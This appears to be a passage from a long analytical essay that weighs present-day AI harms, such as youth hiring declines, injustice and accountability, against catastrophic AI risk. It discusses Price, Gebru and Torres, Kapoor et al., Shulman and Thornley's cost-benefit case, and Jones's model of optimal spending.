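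In France, the central bank and the business school HEC Paris studied hiring in more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Permanent hires of young software developers fell by 42%. According to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*, the 28.3% drop amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year. But fewer young people were also leaving exposed jobs, and companies that used AI heavily had not significantly reduced their total staff.

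Statistics Canada found the opposite pattern. Youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could most easily replace people, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

| Country | Measure for young workers | Jobs more exposed to AI | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Number employed, ages 22–25 | Down about 11% | Up about 10% |
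| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15–29 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

None of the three studies shows that AI caused these changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data. The French researchers did not measure how heavily companies used AI until early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, and Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* lists other possible causes, including higher interest rates and remote work. A co-author of the Canadian study pointed to American tariffs, a surge in immigration, and the possibility that companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

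Another American study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. This result and that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues could both be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop widens the gap they measure without adding to unemployment.

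This is clearly a present-day problem, and economists have detailed records for millions of people, but they still can't say how much of it is due to AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment. This uncertainty matters for policy because a subsidy for hiring beginners might help whatever the cause, whereas a tax on automation would do little for young people if the cause were interest rates. So the evidence argument supports prioritising problems with a measurable cause and a testable remedy, and only some present-day problems fit that description.

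Another, more basic reply is that a harm's severity does not depend on how easily people can measure it. If officials acted only on what they could count, they would neglect every danger that had not happened yet, including those they could still prevent.

Loi and colleagues reply that multiplying a probability by a payoff works best when the probability is a frequency observed over many trials, as with coin flips. The probabilities in the debate about advanced AI come from expert opinion, they argue, and putting them into a formula hides how little anyone knows. This fairly describes the inputs to Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, but it doesn't follow that a government may leave the possibility of catastrophe out of its decisions.

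*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) responds to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. Huw Price, a philosopher who was academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can reasonably ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its boosters fail, but they had no large statistical trials to support the warning, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said that it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the real risk at about one in 100 launches. Launching without better numbers was still a choice, and Price makes the same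 point about doing nothing on AI.

Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit, that a technology that might threaten everyone should be no riskier than commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.1% is ten thousand times as high, although it covers a century rather than a single flight, so the two are hardly comparable. Price also holds that people who want to set the risk aside need much stronger evidence than people who want to examine it, because wrongly dismissing a real catastrophe would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about an imaginary one.

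One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry when probabilities are tiny, but replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. That reply relies on the same expert opinions that AlgorithmWatch distrusts. But for the objection to apply to AI, critics would have to show that the true probability is tiny, and doubts about the quality of the estimates cannot show that.

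Price's principle is a good answer to *Nature*'s editors, who dismissed the concern as fearmongering, but a weaker one to AlgorithmWatch, which already takes long-term risks seriously. The principle also sets only a low bar for attention, so it doesn't settle how to divide a budget between two problems that both meet it. Price wanted one research community to work on both.

### Justice

Two parents in the Netherlands could make the same mistake on a form, and the one without Dutch citizenship was more likely to be investigated. Supporters of the justice argument object to how harm is distributed as well as to the total amount. The people an AI system harms often had less money and power to begin with, while others get the benefits.

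Some of these people work for the AI industry. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), studies the workers AI companies depend on, many of them in the global South, in jobs that are poorly paid and insecure. She told TIME that the picture of a machine with no humans involved is "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a theory by Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres about why AI developers overlook such people. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices, such as racism and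 ableism, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and result in systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

A history of this kind might explain why a movement overlooks certain victims, and it gives outsiders a reason to check whether it has. But we can't use it to judge whether an advanced system would escape human control, because that depends on the system and the precautions around it, not on what the first people to worry about it believed.

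Loi and colleagues offer a different defence of the justice argument, one that does not depend on anyone's motives. In an ethics of rights, a government may not violate one person's basic rights even if many others would benefit. Dignity and justice cannot be measured in units, so a calculation that adds up lives tends to omit or underweight them. This view conflicts with that of Greaves and MacAskill, whose calculations allow a large enough future benefit to outweigh anything the same money could do now.

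But concern for rights doesn't obviously favour putting present-day harms first. An AI catastrophe would violate the rights of everyone it killed, including the worst-off people alive today. It is also unclear why it should matter whether victims are identifiable. Seat belt laws save people whom nobody can name in advance, and few would say that makes the laws less just.

The justice argument is most convincing where an institution has done the harm. The Dutch state owed those parents their money, and it could not have refused to pay because €780 million would save more lives in a malaria programme, just as a borrower cannot refuse to repay a bank by giving the money to charity. Governments and companies therefore have a strong duty to stop the wrongs they are committing and to compensate the victims. The argument gives much less guidance to a foundation choosing which problem to work on,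 or a graduate choosing a career, if they had no part in the harm.

### Accountability

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Loi and colleagues quote this as an example of technological determinism, the assumption that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. If AGI is coming anyway, the main question left is how to align it with human values. Whether to build it, who should build it and under what constraints no longer look like decisions, and nobody is held responsible for them.

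Critics who put present-day harms first also think that warnings about superintelligence are convenient for companies. They argue that such a warning costs a company nothing in the near term, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can fund safety research and appear responsible while it avoids questions about its energy use or about chatbots that manipulate their users. Gebru and Torres accuse the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because developers can write safety protocols for a task with clear limits but not for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

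AlgorithmWatch's work illustrates what accountability involves in practice. It develops methods for assessing how a system will affect fundamental rights, and investigates the conditions of the workers who train AI. It also examined how language models handled elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that the models' safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. In each case, a company or agency can be asked to explain itself and fix the problem.

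*Nature*'s editorial made a similar accusation, comparing talk of existential risk to a magician's sleight of hand. Price objects that people in disputes about safety often attack the motives of those who warn of a danger, and that this rarely helps to judge the warning. Many of the scientists worried about AI, such as Stuart Russell, are academics. A company with a selfish reason to talk about a danger may still be right about it.

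The claim that such warnings do companies no harm holds only until governments act on them. A limit on how powerful a model a company may train would affect its business more directly than most rules about biased software. The accountability argument is therefore strongest against a company that warns of catastrophe while resisting all binding rules. It does not justify ignoring catastrophic risk, because regulators have a strong reason to inspect a product whose own maker calls it a possible threat to humanity. Whether discussion of existential risk draws attention away from present harms is a separate empirical question.

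### Legitimacy

Critics of longtermism worry that anyone who claims to act on behalf of future people will be accountable to nobody, because people who do not exist yet cannot vote, complain or sue. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that longtermists give people alive today no special claim on policy. It argues that under longtermism, the interests of future people decide everything because they are the hypothetical majority.

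CEPS contrasts this with ordinary policymaking, in which officials compare a proposal with what would happen without it, discount its future effects, and weigh survival alongside other goals such as education, decent jobs and healthy ecosystems. Stopping AI to avoid one distant danger could also mean losing its help with other dangers, for example in monitoring infectious diseases or cutting carbon emissions. CEPS wants policymakers to consider the long term without neglecting other concerns.

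Part of this criticism misdescribes longtermism. CEPS treats an allowance for the chance that a future effect never happens as part of discounting. Longtermists also make that allowance, as Tarsney does with cancelling events, and reject only the discounting of welfare itself. CEPS also claims that longtermists overlook pandemics, but preventing pandemics has long been a typical project of the effective altruism movement. The point about trade-offs and the worry about who decides are sounder.

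Loi and colleagues give an example of that worry. In 2022 a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with the American senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement gave a private foundation access to a lawmaker, but it isn't evidence that the fellow changed any decision or that voters would have minded.

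The legitimacy argument is more useful for settling who should decide than what they should decide. Living citizens may care about their great-grandchildren, and presumably want to avoid dying in a catastrophe themselves. Their wishes can also conflict with the evidence argument. In a 2025 survey that DG Trésor cites, 62% of French people thought that AI put jobs at risk. A government that answered to them would act now, before it had the proof that the evidence argument requires.

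African governments' public statements and AI strategies are useful evidence of what political leaders put first when they choose for themselves. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and how specific its plans were.

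AI safety can be divided into two kinds. "Proximate" safety concerns near-term problems with existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and algorithmic bias. "Structural" safety concerns longer-term problems, such as AI concentrating power in a few states or companies, or advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare.

All fourteen strategies strongly emphasised development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's gave safety high prominence, and six gave it low prominence. Leaders' public statements were similar. Iluobe and Selvan classed four of the eleven governments and bodies as "development champions", which promote AI for growth and say little about risk. Ethiopia was one of them, even though its written strategy scored fairly well on safety. Discussion of safety was overwhelmingly about proximate risks, and structural risks received little attention anywhere.

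This can be read as supporting the present-harms side, because governments far from Silicon Valley worry much more about disinformation and data privacy than about superintelligence. But they rank both kinds of risk well below economic growth. Ministers' speeches are also weak evidence of what citizens think, especially where elections are not free. Iluobe and Selvan add that the material shows how governments present AI in public, which can differ from what they do.

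Iluobe and Selvan do not think that the governments have chosen well. They argue that the harms have already arrived, in reply to people who say poor countries can reasonably neglect safety because they have more urgent needs. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for instance, doctored audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that proximate risks get more attention than structural ones because they fit existing regulations and have identifiable victims who put pressure on politicians. A government can therefore respond to its citizens and still neglect a danger that has not yet produced any victims.

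They also point out that structural risks raise their own problem of legitimacy. A few rich countries are writing the rules for advanced AI, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Most Africans will have to live with rules they had no say in. CEPS and AlgorithmWatch make the same complaint on behalf of citizens in Europe.

### Transformative AI and slow institutions

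Some people best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI still expect it to transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation, STABL, and explain the outlook behind it. They sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects on society, such as regulation and organisational habits.

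Kapoor and colleagues write that many chief executives of AI companies see the technology's potential but ignore the bottlenecks. They say the same of some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI because they assume nothing else could contain it. Other people understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and try to protect them by limiting the use of AI. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

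Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show the difference. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptic that trials are an obstacle and ask how to make them faster, for example by running some tests in computer simulations and rethinking how regulators work.

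They differ from much of the present-harms camp because they count the harm from rejecting AI as well as the harm from adopting it. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. By their reasoning, a death in a crash that a self-driving car would have avoided is as much a present-day harm as a wrongful fraud accusation, although the victim is much harder to identify.

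They differ from many longtermists over what to do about the dangers. Aligning AI systems is only one of the defences they want. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think safety cannot depend on every model behaving well or on keeping models away from people who would misuse them. They therefore want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the central defence, and they call it the most neglected one.

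All of this depends on how much time institutions have to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues believe that the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but think that most tests of this use tasks whose results are easy to check. They see a widening gap on open-ended work, and when they had AI agents attempt their own research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But if the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right about 2027, there may be very little time to reform a drug regulator or a benefits office before much more capable systems arrive. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, partly for early warning of such a change.

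## The case for preventing AI catastrophe that counts only people alive today

Critics who put present-day harms first often object that longtermists give too much weight to people who don't exist yet. The cost-benefit case avoids this objection. Even a government that gives future generations no weight has a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because its own citizens would be among the dead.

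Carl Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in a 2021 podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. American agencies were already willing to spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life. At that rate, the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, so even slightly reducing the probability of that happening would be worth a lot of money. Shulman later worked out the details with the philosopher Elliott Thornley.

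### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not a price at which anyone would agree to be killed. Economists estimate it by asking people directly or by comparing the wages of dangerous and safe jobs.

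Shulman and Thornley use the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, and a government could apply the same method to catastrophes without adopting a new moral theory.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

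Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

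They propose a suite of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the suite to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in five steps:

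1. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people. Each American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least 5/9, and a 0.1-point cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
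4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion.

The suite passes the test even on the last figure, although most of the inputs are deliberately chosen to understate its benefits. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate, and they leave out benefits to foreigners and the smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. Using that cut, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of life, $11.8 million, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

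The margin is smaller under other official measures. Health economists often put a dollar value on a year of healthy life rather than a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the suite costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers have used since the 1990s, it would be worth half that, and the suite as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation.

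The estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points matters more than any of these choices and has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that, as far as anyone can tell, resemble ours. They claim that the suite would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. The thought experiment makes this claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it.

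### The part of the bill that is for AI

Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs total about $320 billion. Pandemic measures account for roughly $300 billion of that, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion, or about 3%. The suite could therefore pass the test even if its AI component achieved nothing.

The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. AI has no comparable disaster on record, so the $10 billion for AI has to be judged separately.

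Shulman and Thornley don't do this, but their figures make it easy. If a 0.1-point cut is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion breaks even at

0.1 × 10/646 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

To break even, $10 billion of spending would need about one chance in 65,000 of preventing a global catastrophe this decade. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI works out at about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove roughly 1/700 of that risk. If only Americans already alive count, the chance needed to break even rises to about one in 53,000.

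On some assumptions, this test is easy to pass. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, $10 billion would cut it by more than six times what the test requires. Tarsney's less cautious figure is about 15 times too small to pass, and his cautious one is about 77,000 times too small. All three figures cover a century or more, whereas Shulman and Thornley count only the benefits within a decade, so the comparison makes AI spending look better than it should.

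The cost-benefit case therefore avoids longtermism's most disputed moral premise, but it depends more on how effective the spending is. Using Tarsney's cautious figure, a longtermist can still favour existential-risk work if humanity might settle other stars. A government that counts only its living citizens can't justify spending with weak results by appealing to a vast future.

The programme must also do more good than harm, and Muehlhauser's colleagues could not agree on which measures would do so. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold) observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing that risk.

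Shulman and Thornley also raise the possibility that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away, in which case spending now would save few lives within the ten years they count. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are even roughly right, they largely remove this doubt.

### Jones's model of optimal spending

Shulman and Thornley test one package of measures, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) how large the budget should be. He begins with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and bases his own estimates on the value of life.

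American agencies value a life at about $10 million. To avoid a 1% risk of death, a person would on that basis pay $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. That would be the right amount only if money could buy complete safety, so Jones builds a model in which spending buys some safety and people have to decide when to stop. They should stop when

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here c is consumption and x is spending on mitigation, meaning anything that reduces the risk. The probability of extinction, δ, falls as x rises. V is the value of the life people can expect to have if they survive, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The left side is the benefit of consuming one more dollar now. The right side is the benefit of spending that dollar on a slightly better chance of being alive later. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, the condition becomes

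s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure for this. He sets the risk at 1% and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so on this rough estimate it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

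The full model needs an assumption about how much spending reduces risk. The baseline assumes a single 1% chance of extinction, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, which, as Jones puts it in a later presentation, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a 0.67% risk. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the optimal budget falls to 5.9% of GDP a year.

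None of this counts future generations. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, and counts each of its lives as worth twice the remaining life of an average American today, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. In this model, purely selfish people would therefore spend more than half as much as mildly altruistic ones. Growiec and Prettner also find large spending optimal in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

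Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all, and the value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The optimal budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and exactly zero in almost all the rest.

Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

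ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, comfortably above one. If the spending is five times less effective, or if a fifth as much of the risk is removable, the product drops to 0.6 and the optimum is zero. A risk of 0.1% instead of 1% gives 0.3, with the same result. The zero runs are mostly those in which a small risk coincides with poor means of reducing it.

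### The cost of ten years of spending

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000, yet the model's optimum is to spend more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

The discrepancy comes from T. In the model, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but people weigh the cost as if they were giving up the money for only one year. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of it. Once the cost covers all ten years, T drops out of the condition above, the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the optimum is zero. The rough estimate also shrinks, because its 1.8% of a year's income is the total for the whole period, or about 0.18% a year for ten years.

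This correction weakens Jones's argument less than it might seem, because a 1% risk is low compared with the estimates he cites. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In the ten-year version of the model, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so each of Jones's results still holds if the risk is ten times as high. He finds that spending 8.3% of GDP is optimal when the risk is 0.5%. With the correction, that level is optimal when the risk is 5%, and his headline figure of 15.8% is optimal when the risk is 10%, which is also Ord's estimate.

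So Jones's conclusion holds for someone who is as concerned about the risk as the surveyed researchers. Contrary to his claim, it does not hold for someone who thinks the risk is only 1%, unless mitigation works much better than he assumes. Spending a year's GDP would have to eliminate about four-fifths of the removable risk instead of half. The risk never exceeds 2% in his random runs, so optimal spending would also be zero in most of them.

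Jones's model is a poor guide to small budgets because it assumes that the first dollar is hardly more effective than the next. In its baseline, the first $10 billion reduces the risk by only about 0.0001 points, a fourteenth of what Shulman and Thornley's test requires, but in a neglected field the first few billion probably pay for the best ideas. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so governments had to decide whether to spend billions, not trillions.

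Jones has recommended different levels of spending. In his presentation, he describes $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he puts the minimum at 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, but says he can't say exactly how much is right, only that it is far more than current spending.

### What the money would buy

Jones models mitigation spending in general, not AI governance specifically. The model treats spending on safety research, inspectors or bunkers as equally effective, so a large optimal budget doesn't show that any particular law or institution is worth having. Jones ends by asking which strategies would be effective, and suggests slowing down to invest in safety research, concentrating on narrow systems such as medical ones, or taxing AI chips to pay for research.

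The argument for governance is that the companies are unlikely to spend enough on safety by themselves. Jones described the problem to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory reasons that it should race because the others will race regardless, and because it may be safer than they are. Economists would expect firms in this position to underinvest in safety, and the usual remedy is a rule or a tax.

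Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responded to Jones at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, he praised Jones for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data, but questioned how Jones describes both the danger and the remedy. He considered the danger from AI more speculative than that from COVID-19, which had a clear connection to individual deaths. He also found it less clear what investing in AI safety means, whereas the cost of limiting COVID-19 was well defined.

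Lashkari also doubted that mitigation can be separated from AI development. Jones treats the pace of AI as given and asks how much to spend on safety alongside it, but most of the measures that leading researchers have proposed would affect development itself. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, went further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, and that nobody will do that because AI is too valuable.

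Gans exaggerates, since research on how to make systems safe is also a way to deal with the risk, even if its results are uncertain. But if slowing AI is a large part of the remedy, the main loss would be that people alive today wait longer for new medicines and higher incomes. That loss would not appear in any budget, but a cost-benefit test that counts only their interests has to include it in full. Neither Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion nor Jones's x includes it.

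The survey figures are another weak point. Lashkari listed several biases that could distort them, including the framing of the questions and people's tendency to avoid very low or very high probabilities. The corrected model justifies large budgets at a probability of 5% but none at 1%, so an error of a few percentage points could change the result.

### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

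Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, can use the value of a statistical life only by assuming that the loss of everyone is as bad as all the individual losses added together. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025), another economist at the conference, tested this assumption against how governments approach asteroid defence. An asteroid collision could destroy a city or, much more rarely, civilisation.

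NASA and the European Space Agency account for nearly all of the world's spending on the asteroid threat. Chevalier estimates that American efforts, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path, halved the risk and cut the chance of an impact fatal to the United States over ten years by about 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. The efforts cost at most about $3 billion, so the government spent as if each life were worth about $0.75 million. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

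If Shulman and Thornley had used $0.75 million, their 0.1-point cut in risk would be worth only about $69 billion, and the suite would fail a cost-benefit test. The AI component would have to cut risk by about 0.014 points to break even, instead of 0.0015. Chevalier suggests two explanations for the low spending: people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may care a great deal but find very small probabilities hard to judge.

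The second explanation seems more plausible. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, which doesn't suggest indifference. Low spending is also weak evidence against the claim that governments spend too little. Chevalier's estimate is better evidence about politics than about values. It suggests that a government may fail to act on its own cost-benefit rules even when the danger is uncontroversial and the technology works.

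Chevalier also points out that a country can give the vaccines it buys to its own citizens first, but safety from extinction benefits every country, including those that paid nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay. A rival could also respond to costly American limits on AI by taking more risks, which would undo some of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley emphasise that cooperation makes more measures worthwhile. A programme that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could split the bill and each gain more than it paid.

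### Where this case stops short of longtermism

A longtermist would want governments to do some things that this test rejects. The clearest examples are what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which help the long-run future but do little for people alive today. One such good is a refuge, a well-supplied shelter from which a small group could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. A refuge might save a few thousand people out of eight billion, so it is a terrible investment if the goal is to save present lives. A longtermist would value it because those few thousand survivors could keep the disaster from ending human history.

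The test also limits what a government will spend to protect people alive today. On Shulman and Thornley's harsh assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would justify the United States spending up to $646 billion. Someone who thought the loss of all future generations was overwhelmingly bad would spend far more. Shulman and Thornley write that this could mean paying researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky technologies and building sealed underground colonies, funded by higher taxes on consumption and cuts to pensions and medical care.

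They conclude that such a policy would be democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. They think there are moral objections to forcing it on people, but that even without those it would not survive an election. They therefore want longtermists to ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports.

Longtermists can reply that they never asked for sealed colonies. A person can believe that future people count equally and also that a state may demand only so much from its citizens, just as someone can value foreigners' lives equally without wanting to tax a country into poverty to save them. This is a fair defence of most longtermists, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that not all of them accept the premise that leads to the extreme policy. But a longtermist who accepts limits still has to say when a safety measure costs too much,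 and cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, provides a way to do so.

Shulman and Thornley say that longtermists would give up very little safety by accepting the ordinary cost-benefit test, for two reasons. They believe that the most effective measures, including AI safety and governance, already pass it. They also point out that a safety measure removes less risk when others are already in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but if a government already has one, adding the other removes only 0.25.

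The two policies do overlap, but the belief that expensive measures add little is mostly an assumption, and it is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. If research and ordinary regulation did not make advanced systems safe, the remaining options might be both very costly and very effective. In that case, the gap between the two policies would be large. Even with the same budget, a government that counted only the living would spend relatively more on nuclear risk and less on AI than a longtermist would, because nuclear war is far more likely to kill billions than to end humanity for good (5% against 0.1% this century, by Ord's estimates).

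Shulman and Thornley let longtermism influence the budget only through what citizens are willing to pay for things that don't benefit them. Agencies have sometimes counted this. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay so that wheelchair users could get in. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar goods. Longtermists could try to raise that sum by persuading people. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

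In return, Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this limit, in private as well as in public, and to keep to it even after governments have funded everything within it. Otherwise, other citizens might fear that longtermists with power would sacrifice them for future generations. The commitment would be hard to verify because nobody can check what officials believe, but a rule written into law would bind them whatever they believed.

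### Permanent losses other than extinction

The value of a statistical life puts a price on deaths, but some of the outcomes longtermists fear would cause no additional deaths. The forum post *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* argues that extinction is the only existential risk whose prevention is easy to justify for the sake of people alive today. Its other examples include lock-in of bad values, an irreversible loss of technology, and a civilisation that stagnates far below what it could have achieved. These risks are existential because humanity would lose its long-term potential, which matters little to someone who counts only the present generation.

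Some readers of the post disagreed. They argued that an irreversible loss of technology would be a disaster for the people who lived through it. They also argued that an AI system that imposed its own values on the world would probably do so by taking control from humans, so preventing it would be part of the same work that prevents extinction. Another reader replied that people alive today have a reason to prevent a collapse, but they also have many other pressing problems, and preventing a collapse becomes a much higher priority only if the centuries afterwards count.

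That answer seems right. For example, people alive today have an obvious interest in stopping a stable dictatorship that they would have to live under. But if it lasted a thousand years, they would bear only the first few decades of the harm, and the cost-benefit case would leave out the rest.

Lashkari raised a similar problem from within economics, asking about mass unemployment, concentrated economic and political power, and the loss of the sense of purpose people get from work. These would harm people alive today, so a cost-benefit analysis could include them in principle, but Jones's does not, and neither does Shulman and Thornley's. Their figures therefore understate what present people have to lose from AI, and cannot be used to assess governance work whose main aim is to stop a government or company from becoming too powerful.

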